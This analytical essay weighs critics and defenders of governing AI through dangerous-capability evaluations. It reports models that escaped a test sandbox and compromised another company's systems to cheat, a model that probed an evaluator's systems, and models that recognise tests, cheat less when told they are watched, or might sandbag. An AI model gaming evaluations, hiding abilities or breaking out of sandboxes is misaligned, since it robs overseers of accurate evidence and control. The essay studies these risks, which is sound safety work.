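# Where Critics and Defenders of Evaluation-Centered AI Governance Disagree

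## What evaluation-centered governance is and how the two sides divide

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. The evaluations that matter most for policy test for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Under evaluation-centered governance, how a developer may proceed depends on the results. If a model shows a dangerous ability, the developer must strengthen its safeguards, limit it to fewer users, or wait. Several AI companies have run versions of this system voluntarily since 2023, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), by the research institute GovAI.

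Testing is central because developers train a model and then find out what it has learned, rather than designing its abilities one by one. Barnett and Thiergart note in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that developers don't know what a system will be capable of until they test it, "and sometimes not even then". They wrote the paper as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and are among the critics of relying on such tests.

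### What a test looks like

In the biological case, the worry is that a chatbot could replace the expert adviser whom a would-be attacker lacks. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the experiment that would settle the matter. Two groups of reasonably talented people with no relevant training would receive some money and basic equipment, but only one group would have the model. Both would be told to produce and release a particular weapon, and the experimenters would count the successes in each group.

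Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties. They can have a human expert coach novices over chat, see where the coaching helps, and turn the transcripts into questions for a model. Or they can quiz the model on biology and chemistry, which Karnofsky said in 2024 was the usual kind of method. Quizzing is by far the cheapest option, but it is also the least direct measure of what testers want to know.

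The choice of stand-in can change the answer. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from a Washington think tank, reports two results on the same broad risk. In one study, non-experts using a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would imply a success rate of about 34% in the other group. In the second study, a trial in which 153 participants did laboratory work, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage task. The results may differ because writing a protocol and carrying it out take different skills, but a trial of that size could also miss a modest effect.

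Who gets the help also matters. CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a partly built ladder, to which AI adds some of the missing rungs. In August 2026 researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, synthesized nearly 300 and recovered 16 that worked. They needed expert staff, specially tuned models and extensive screening, so the result is little evidence of how much AI would help a novice, though it is more relevant to a well-equipped laboratory.

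Cyber tests can resemble real attacks much more closely, because the whole attack takes place on computers. In July 2026, one such test led to a real attack. OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

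A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Bringing it out is called elicitation and involves better prompts, software tools and further training. Karnofsky wants experienced people to have the time to do it properly. A high score can also mislead if the model has memorized similar problems. Neither score shows whether a model would use an ability unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), assigns that question to propensity evaluations, a separate family of tests that measure tendencies such as resisting shutdown.

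### From a score to a safeguard

An evaluation score has no effect until someone attaches a consequence to it, usually through an if-then commitment. This is a promise that if a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability named in advance, the developer will have stated safeguards in place or will delay. In Karnofsky's example, the threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

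In his example, the developer may therefore offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. It must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy or even keep the model.

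Most test tasks are easier than the real task, so a commitment can include a buffer by taking effect when the threshold looks near. Evaluators can judge how near it is by testing for precursor capabilities, the lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. In the procedure that Barnett and Thiergart reconstruct from developers' published plans, evaluators work out how a future model could do harm and decide which lesser abilities would have to come first. They then design tasks for those abilities and try to get the current model to perform them. If it ever does, the developer stops until sufficient precautions exist.

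A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking thresholds to safeguards. In 2024, OpenAI's framework rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. The company could deploy a model only if it rated medium or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it rated high or below. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework also named critical levels, but left the company to choose the matching safeguards case by case. A framework can therefore define a threshold precisely while leaving the required response vague. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to these documents, uses separate categories for what result counts as crossing a threshold and what action that result obligates.

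Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), for example, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. In May 2025 the company activated its level-three protections, which include defenses against misuse and theft of model weights. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company did this because its argument that the risk was low had become too weak to rely on, although nobody had shown that the risk was high.

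### The argument in five premises

Laid out in full, the case for governing this way needs something like the following:

1. Danger gives measurable warning. Some weaker ability appears first, early enough for people to respond.
2. Tests detect the warning.
3. Developers and evaluators report the results truthfully.
4. Someone with the power to act on the results does so.
5. Governments and companies would not adopt any better policy instead.

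If the first four premises all hold, the system would work. Suppose a person gives each premise an 80% chance and treats them as independent. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A critic would take that as a reason not to rely on the system to prevent a catastrophe. A defender can reply with the fifth premise, that a 41% chance is much better than a policy no legislature will pass. A defender can also reply that the premises can hold in part, since a late warning may still leave time for some precautions and a company that responds half-heartedly still does something. Such partial protection is worth more against repeated misuse than against a single irreversible loss of control.

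Critics attack different premises. Barnett and Thiergart list ten assumptions behind current testing, three about evaluating existing models and seven about forecasting future ones, and nearly all of them fall under the first two premises. They include the assumptions that testers have thought of every route to harm, that failure at the test task rules out success at the dangerous one, and that precursor abilities appear early enough for testers to notice them before the dangerous ones arrive. Barnett and Thiergart mention honest reporting only as something regulators might require of developers, and they barely discuss the politics of rival policies. Others press those two points. Each later section examines one or more of the five premises.

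### What makes a question a crux

A question is a crux for someone if changing their answer to it would also change their conclusion. Suppose a couple are arguing about how to get to the airport. She wants to take the train because she expects heavy traffic, but she would drive if she learned that the road was clear, so traffic is her crux. They also disagree about whether the coffee at the station is any good, but that is a mere point of disagreement, because settling it wouldn't change either person's plans. Her crux may also differ from his. If he wants to drive because of the luggage, a traffic report could change her mind but not his.

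People who disagree about AI testing often argue over points that are not cruxes, meaning that settling them would not change their overall view. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (Habryka and Greenblatt, 2023), an early long exchange on the subject, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, spent much of his time on the name. "Scaling" means building larger and more capable models, and he thought the phrase implied that a company could obviously do this responsibly. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research, agreed that the name was bad but still thought the policies were worthwhile, so the name was not a crux for him.

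They disagreed more deeply about the tests themselves. Habryka doubted that anyone could write benchmarks that would stay reliable once a company had billions of dollars at stake in getting past them. Greenblatt thought reasonably good tests for dangerous levels of ability were possible, but did not claim they would still work on a capable model heavily trained to look weak.

### The 2023 quarrel and the positions that came out of it

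That exchange was part of the dispute that led to the present positions. In 2023 the testing group ARC Evals, now METR, worked with Karnofsky on the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a developer would say what level of capability it could handle safely and under what conditions going further would be too dangerous. Anthropic soon published one. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) objected that developers should have started from established risk management, as practiced in other industries. Habryka complained that Anthropic had promised but not yet written the most important part, its plans for more dangerous future models. He proposed plainer "conditional pause commitments", in which a company would state when it would stop and when it would resume. METR's own introduction to the idea allowed an exception to pausing. A company that had exhausted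 other ways of stopping reckless rivals might in some scenarios keep scaling, provided it said openly that this was no longer safe. Some readers took the policies for promises to pause, and others took them for working plans. Karnofsky holds Anthropic partly responsible for this confusion, which became acute when the company rewrote its policy in February 2026.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue for the critics' side that evaluations are too limited for governance to rest on them. They think evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability and, with enough effort, can help assess some misuse risks, but cannot set an upper limit on a model's abilities, reliably forecast those of future models, or robustly assess autonomous systems. They would still run the tests, but in *Declare and Justify*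 they propose that a developer publish the assumptions behind its safety argument, submit its justifications to outside experts, and halt if the justifications fall short. Because they also think many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified well, their rule would probably stop much frontier work. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a harsher essay by a writer with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that the testing enterprise is itself harmful because it shifts the burden of proof away from companies and because the evaluators are not independent of them.

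Habryka's objection is more about politics than measurement. He wanted safety advocates to tell policymakers in 2023 that progress was already too fast, and to press for measures with immediate effect, above all limits on the computing power companies may use for training. He also considers legal liability for harms and moratoriums on data centers useful. A conditional promise requires nothing of anyone until its condition is met, and Habryka believes the talent and money spent on such promises would have done more good making the direct case. He therefore rejects the fifth premise and has considerable doubt about the fourth.

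The AI researcher Stephen Casper accepts testing but thinks it falls short of accountability. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, 2026), which he wrote with three co-authors, examines what happens to evaluators' findings. It found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record for 154 of 179 findings of significant risk. Companies may have fixed some of those problems quietly, which the count would miss, but fixes that outsiders cannot trace are close to what Casper and his co-authors are complaining about. They favor formal procedures for response and follow-up, like those that drug, transport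 and finance regulators already have.

Karnofsky makes a more modest case for company frameworks than the one critics usually attack. He is an interested party, since he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy. He says the frameworks were meant to make companies prepare safeguards quickly, to try out practices that regulators might later require, and to build a shared understanding of the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He looks for the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", and he values small gains because he rejects the view that the world either gets dramatically better safety measures or faces near-certain disaster. His best example is Anthropic's defense against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to break its own rules. He believes this defense is stronger for certain weapons-related uses than it would have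 been without something like the policy. He is "pretty uncertain" whether it was worth all the effort.

METR, which helped start evaluation-centered governance, now describes its mission as discovering and publishing evidence about what advanced systems can do, what risks follow and how well the mitigations work. An evaluation can serve that purpose without a threshold attached. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing companies against safety standards is premature, because no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. She argues that the underlying evidence should be public while people work out the standards. This approach depends less on the fourth premise than an if-then commitment does, because nobody has to promise a response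 in advance, but it still needs an audience that can make a developer change course.

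## What it shows when a model fails a dangerous-capability test

A model fails a dangerous-capability test when it does not complete the dangerous task, which is the result a developer hopes for. Critics and defenders mostly agree about what a success means but disagree about what a failure means. Evaluation-centered governance relies heavily on failures, because a developer that goes ahead without extra safeguards usually justifies the decision by citing tasks its model failed.

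### Lower bounds and upper bounds

The critics' argument has four steps:

1. If a model completes a task, it is able to complete that task.
2. If a model doesn't complete a task, the cause may be nothing more than weak elicitation.
3. Testers have no reliable way to know when they have brought out everything a model can do.
4. So a success sets a lower bound on the model's ability, but a failure does not set an upper bound.

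A lower bound is a level the model certainly reaches, and an upper bound is a level it certainly does not exceed. Showing that a model is too weak to be dangerous requires an upper bound.

Barnett and Thiergart's main example is CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark that tested whether models could exploit buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding (the software and tools around it), and the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Treating the original 5% as the model's limit would have underestimated its success rate by a factor of at least 14.

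Testers still run into this problem with models newer than GPT-4 Turbo. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on a simulated network that it estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. No model it tested could finish until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget runs out first on the longest tasks, which tend to be the worrying ones. AISI also found that bigger budgets helped both older and newer models, but helped the newer ones more. A tester who keeps last year's budget will therefore underestimate this year's models by more than last year's. The apparent speed of progress also depends on the budget. According to the news site The Decoder, the length of task that models can handle doubles every 40 to 50 days when AISI allows 50 million tokens,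 instead of every 67 to 91.

Success doesn't always prove an ability either, because a model can succeed by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that models attempt this in its cyber tests, and that its count of attempts is probably too low because its monitor may miss some. In one test, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model persisted to the point of writing and running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Its failure gave no evidence about the ability being tested, since nobody could have done the task, but the record of the attempt was informative about the model's behavior.

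When a model rarely fails, its test results can't establish an upper bound on its capabilities. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in May 2026 two leading models succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in an AISI test suite, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. A month later, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound, and reported that it could not get one. METR still judged the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on the trend from earlier models, a little information from Anthropic, and some visible weaknesses, such as misreading nuanced instructions. It also said it wanted more time, tests and information. This is a reasonable way to form an opinion, but it depends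 heavily on evidence other than the test scores. So does METR's (2026) assessment of the successor model, Mythos 5.2. METR was "uncertain" but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

### What a hundred failures establish

Suppose testers give a model 100 independent attempts at a task and it fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 100 straight failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 2.95%. Any higher p would make such a run even less likely, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%. The "rule of three" gives a quick estimate of this 95% upper limit, which is roughly 3/n after n failures and no successes.

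So a failure can give a kind of upper bound on the model's capabilities, and defenders can fairly use it, but it covers little.

A success rate below 3% may still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts in the test. Someone who later ran it 300 times would have a 95% chance of at least one success. This matters a lot in hacking, where an attacker can often see immediately that an attempt has worked, and less in biology, where each attempt takes laboratory time.

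The attempts also have to be independent, and the tasks have to resemble the ones that matter. If the testers made ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model either can or cannot do a given task, they have ten independent results rather than 100. The upper limit on the share of such tasks it can do is then about 26%. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model which answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real attackers don't draw their problems from it.

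Most importantly, the bound holds only for the prompts, tools and budget that the testers used. If GPT-4 Turbo's first testers had made 100 independent attempts and seen five successes, the same sort of calculation would have put its success rate below about 10%. With 10,000 attempts and 500 successes, the limit would have tightened to about 5.4%. Both limits would have been correct for that setup, but the model could still have reached 71% with a different one.

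It helps to put a number on this. Say that before the test there is a 10% chance that the model has the dangerous ability. If it does, there is some chance m that the testers' methods miss the ability completely, and otherwise the model is almost sure to succeed at least once in 100 attempts. After 100 failures, the chance that it has the ability is

0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9).

This comes to about 2% if m is 20%, which makes the test very useful, but about 8% if m is 80%, which is barely lower than before the test. More attempts with the same methods don't reduce m. A defender who thinks testers miss one real ability in five and a critic who thinks they miss four in five can both reason correctly from the same 100 failures and still disagree about what to do next.

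### Misuse and autonomous action

How large m is depends partly on who would be using the ability.

If the worry is human misuse, testers only have to find the capabilities an attacker could get out of a model. Barnett and Thiergart grant that this is possible in principle, because evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it on dangerous tasks. Those advantages disappear if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but may not match a well-funded state, whose abilities are hard to estimate because the relevant information is secret. A state may not invest in getting dangerous capabilities out of a model while its own experts can do the same work. It would have more reason to do so once a model offered something new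 or made attacks much cheaper.

Defenders think the standard is achievable because testers can work on elicitation directly. AISI does so for cyber, autonomous systems and criminal misuse, and cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have. This result supports both sides, because it shows that elicitation works and that a test without it can greatly underestimate a model. Attackers may also have tools that did not exist during testing. A company that keeps control of a model can test it again and tighten its safeguards, but it cannot do that for copies of the weights already on other people's machines.

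Anthropic's biological tests of Mythos 5.2 were a serious attempt to outdo attackers, but interpreting the results still took a lot of judgment. Anthropic gave teams the model and 16 hours to work on hard scientific problems, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. On that problem, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. Yet no report has scored higher than 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its higher biological threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with that decision but wants to know what number would have changed it. He is also "not convinced" that the method will catch a sudden jump in advance.

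If the worry is that a model will act on aims of its own, it is no longer enough for testers to elicit its abilities better than other people could. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the model might use abilities that no tester found. A model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task could also look safe but learn what it lacks from material it reads during the task. A developer cannot avoid this kind of risk just by withholding the model from release, because a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from what its developer intended) could cause harm during training or while the company uses it internally.

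Defenders can reasonably find part of this argument strained. If a model still can't do a task after skilled people have prompted it, given it good tools and trained it on the task, they see little reason to suppose that it could do the task unasked. This reply is persuasive as long as the model was trying. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a similar claim, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, as the first step in its case that misalignment risk is low. It lists among the limitations of that case that such capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

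### When the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which might appear in its written reasoning or only in its internal activity. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a model could recognize a hacking test, do badly on purpose, and so lead its developer to install security too weak to contain it. The 100 failures in the earlier example would then show nothing about the model's ability, because a sandbagging model would fail every time however able it was, making m in the formula 100%.

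To sandbag, a model must recognize that it is being tested, have a reason to do badly, and have enough control over its behavior to do so convincingly. Most of the recent evidence concerns recognition, and it comes mostly from tests of how models behave rather than tests of what they can do.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deceptive behavior in AI models, noticed that Claude 4.6 often said it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence about whether the model was aligned. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had significant evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words, so counting how often a model mentions a test will underestimate its evaluation awareness.

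*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November, Mythos 5.2 more often said it suspected a test than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic acknowledged this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also checked the model's internal activity for awareness of tests. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), objects that the company says little about what the awareness did. If the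 model behaved better because it suspected a test, the audit made it look better behaved than it is, but the published figures don't show the direction or size of the effect.

A small experiment tested whether telling a model that it is being evaluated changes how often it cheats. It used Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice placed the model in a honeypot, a staged situation with an opportunity to cheat, and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws,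 which suggests that its unusually good record on honeypots is partly due to recognizing them. peralice rightly calls the work "very tentative", because it took a couple of days and the main comparison uses a single environment.

These results make it harder to assume that no model would deliberately fail a capability test, though none of them shows a model doing so. They also weaken the behavioral tests a developer might use to argue that its model was trying.

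### The 2026 paper on behavioral assurance

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) of Lexsi Labs turn this into a general argument about law and policy. They use "behavioral assurance" to mean drawing conclusions about safety from what a model does in evaluations and in red-teaming, where people try to provoke bad behavior. A model that hides a property during testing can produce the same record as a model that never had it. If the hiding is good enough, better testing of outputs cannot tell the two apart, so a clean record cannot verify that the property is absent.

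Critics consider behavioral testing sufficient to show that a capability is present, and often adequate for setting narrow limits on ability, measuring bias, and checking robustness to specified problems. They think it cannot establish that a model has no hidden objectives, does not deceive, or lacks catastrophic capability. The last of these limitations is the most troublesome for evaluation-centered governance, but it is also the one defenders have the most room to dispute. If a catastrophic task breaks down into narrow steps, and testers can set a credible limit on the model's ability to perform one indispensable step, that limit might also show that the model cannot complete the whole task.

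The paper calls the mismatch an "audit gap". Seth and Sankarapu rank the access an outside checker might have on five levels: observing behavior, reading documentation, partial access to internals, full access to internals, and access embedded in the state. A law or guideline has a gap when independent evaluators can currently get a lower level of access than its accepted evidence seems to assume. In each of the seven main cases, which include the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, evaluators lacked enough access for at least one claim. The coding involves a good deal of judgment, as Seth and Sankarapu admit, and they checked only four of the 21 instruments in their full list against the primary legal text. The argument about identical records doesn't depend on the coding.

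### The defenders' replies

The most direct answer to sandbagging is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further. If evaluators reward a model for succeeding at examples of the dangerous task, a model that was holding back should start to show what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where humans can supply the examples, as they can for known software flaws. But nobody can supply examples of an undiscovered kind of flaw. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in a company benchmark. An unnamed security firm also told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. Training on published flaws may not bring out the skill needed to find bugs that other models miss. This limit is less serious for misuse, since human attackers would have the same trouble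 finding examples.

Another reply relies on the buffer, or safety margin, that an if-then commitment can include. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) described a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one, and it kept the biological safeguards from the previous Fable model. In cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a wider margin and accepted that this would block some harmless requests.

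Margins are a sensible response to an imperfect test, but someone has to decide how wide to make them. Suppose a developer in 2024 had considered a 50% success rate on buffer overflows dangerous. To allow for an improvement proportionally as large as GPT-4 Turbo's, from 5% to 71%, it would have had to act at about 3.5%. A margin that wide would flag many harmless models, and a developer under commercial pressure is unlikely to keep it for long. If typical improvements are much smaller, a modest margin will do. When tests can't establish whether risk is low or high, the developer is in the grey zone, and by setting the margin it is in effect choosing whether to err toward flagging harmless models or missing dangerous ones.

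Defenders can also look inside the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether some feature, such as an intention to deceive, is present. In one set of realistic scenarios that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, such a probe would still raise about ten false alarms for every real case. Seth and Sankarapu also cite a blind exercise in which teams with interpretability tools did materially better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the data.

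Seth and Sankarapu want to add this kind of evidence to the testing that outside evaluators already do. In their pilot, a developer would supply a probe, an experiment that disables internal components to see whether the behavior changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent party would set minimum standards beforehand, reproduce the results on secure hardware, and publish the outcome whatever it was. They concede that a developer could train a model to score well on the probe. They also think the full procedure is not yet feasible for the largest models. For now, internal evidence can lower m somewhat, but it can't give outsiders the upper bound that behavioral tests also fail to provide.

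Some defenders would accept nearly all of this and say that a failed test never had to be the only evidence that a model is safe. Aviation and medicine also rely on imperfect tests and estimates of probability. Seth and Sankarapu answer that physics and chemistry limit how aircraft and medical devices can fail, and that nobody has identified comparable limits for frontier AI. Another approach, AI control, uses monitoring and restrictions so that even a misaligned model would struggle to do serious damage. Anthropic makes claims of this kind in its *Risk Report* alongside its claims about covert capabilities. Control makes it less important to know a model's goals, but it still requires some knowledge of what the model can do, because a sufficiently capable one might get around the restrictions.

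### What would move each side

Evaluators could measure part of m by recording every negative finding with its date, methods and budget, then testing the same models again a year later with better tools. If only one finding in fifty changed, and those were mostly close calls, critics should worry less about misuse. If one in four changed, defenders would have to stop treating a failed test as grounds for lighter safeguards. The true error rate could be higher than the measured one, since the later methods might miss capabilities too. The GPT-4 Turbo and AISI simulated network cases show that reversals happen, but people picked them out because they were striking, so they don't show how often reversals happen.

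Retesting is less useful when a model keeps hiding its ability. To study this, one team could train a model to have an ability and conceal it, and a second team could try to recover the ability without knowing what it was. Critics would have less reason to worry about sandbagging if the second team nearly always succeeded, particularly with abilities it had no examples to train on. A single well-documented case of a frontier model failing a capability test on purpose, without having been trained or told to, should change defenders' views substantially. For ordinary tests of behavior, developers could run the same scenarios with and without signs that the model is being tested and publish the difference, which is close to what cheema is asking for.

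Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, over the next two to three years, behavioral evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence, or if probes and similar methods proved no better than well-designed behavioral tests at telling aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. They would also revise it if oversight bodies came to accept developers' process-based evidence as enough to establish that catastrophic risk was absent. Critics who care more about what is true than about what regulators accept would probably not be persuaded by that last condition.

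## How much warning comes before a dangerous capability

Developers need some idea of how soon a later model will be dangerous, because safeguards take time to build, but even a perfect test of today's model wouldn't show this. Developers usually plan to watch for precursor capabilities and start preparing when one appears. The warning time is the interval between detecting the precursor and the arrival of the dangerous capability. Defenders generally expect it to be long enough to act. Critics think it could be very short or zero, and that nobody can know its length beforehand.

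### Three kinds of jump

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "jump", which people use for three different things.

A steep trend is fast growth at a steady rate. If a measure of ability has doubled every four months for years, the latest doubling adds more than all the earlier ones combined. This can feel like a leap even though anyone could have predicted it by extending the trend.

A trend break occurs when a model scores well above the trend set by earlier models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview may be an example. On Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, the model scored about 5.8 points above a trend line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, putting it roughly five months ahead of the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of that release, considers some mundane explanations. Anthropic may have trained a much larger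 model than usual, in which case the jump may be temporary, or it may tune its models to its own benchmarks, in which case part of the jump doesn't reflect greater capability. Anthropic's later model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored near the old trend line, although it was also less capable than Mythos Preview.

In a threshold crossing, a model improves smoothly but the consequence is abrupt. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time finishes the task 0.6% of the time. At 80% per step it finishes 11% of the time, at 90% it finishes 35%, and at 96.5% it finishes 70%. Testers can get good warning of a threshold crossing, but only if they measure success on each step, because the share of finished tasks stays near zero and then rises quickly.

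### Safety buffers

A safety buffer is the gap between a precursor capability and the dangerous capability it is supposed to signal. Barnett and Thiergart point out that Anthropic's first policy and Google DeepMind's framework discuss buffers explicitly, while OpenAI's framework and a later version of Anthropic's policy depend on them implicitly. They describe three possible scenarios.

In the intended case, testers detect the precursor and the developer finishes its safeguards before the dangerous capability appears. In another case, the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability is smaller than expected, and models cross it between scheduled tests. In the worst case, the two appear together, perhaps because both depend on the same underlying improvement. For example, better software around a model, like the tools that greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's hacking results, might bring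 out both at once.

This argument shows that nobody can guarantee a buffer, but not how often buffers fail, and Barnett and Thiergart give no count of cases. A defender can reply that a complicated ability usually depends on simpler ones, so something weaker should nearly always appear first. That seems right for abilities whose parts testers can list. It is less reassuring if a model approaches the task differently from a person, as in Barnett and Thiergart's example of a language model, trained partly on genomic data, that spots biological threats humans would miss.

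A missing buffer also matters less for misuse than for misalignment. If testers find a dangerous capability only in the finished model, the developer can still keep the model in-house, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that this protects against misuse as long as nobody steals the weights. But a misaligned model could already have done harm by the time testers find the capability.

### The arithmetic of warning

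Suppose that ability grows by doublings on some measure and that each doubling takes D months. The dangerous capability lies k doublings above the precursor, so it arrives kD months later. Testers check every I months. With bad luck the precursor appears just after a test, and nobody notices it for almost I months. The worst-case warning is therefore

kD − I.

On average, the delay is half as long, so the warning is kD − I/2. The table shows the worst case for a precursor three doublings below the dangerous capability.

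| Months per doubling (D) | Months between tests (I) | Worst-case warning (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 15 |
| 3.6 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 1.8 | 6 | −0.6 |
| 3.6 | 1 | 9.8 |
| 1.8 | 1 | 4.4 |

A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year. At that pace, the warning shrinks from 15 months to about five with the same buffer and testing schedule. A trend break the size of Mythos Preview's would eliminate those five months. If growth then became twice as fast again, the warning would be negative, meaning the dangerous capability could arrive before the next scheduled test.

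Whether five months is enough depends on how long safeguards take to build. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and activated its level-three (ASL-3) safeguards 20 months later, in May 2025. To get 20 months' warning with two tests a year, a developer needs a buffer of about 3.7 doublings if ability doubles every seven months, or 7.2 if it doubles every 3.6 months. It would therefore have to start work on safeguards when models had about a thirteenth of the dangerous level of ability in the slower case, or about a 150th in the faster one.

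The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, since the company took 20 months but might have needed less time in an emergency. A developer that already has strong security and good filters can also reuse them for the next model, though it may need to add safeguards that are harder to build.

### How fast the trend is

The best-known estimate of D comes from METR. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group hires professionals to attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take, though it has to estimate the time for some tasks. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time humans take. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

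The tasks used to measure a model's horizon are self-contained and mostly easy to score, and the people attempting them have about as much context as a new hire. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours, or that it can do anything a person could do in two hours. The model's success rate also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

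METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With a buffer of three doublings and two tests a year, the worst-case warning is about 13 months, seven months and under three months, respectively. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which gives nearly five months of warning. People who accept all of METR's data can therefore reach very different conclusions about whether there is time to respond.

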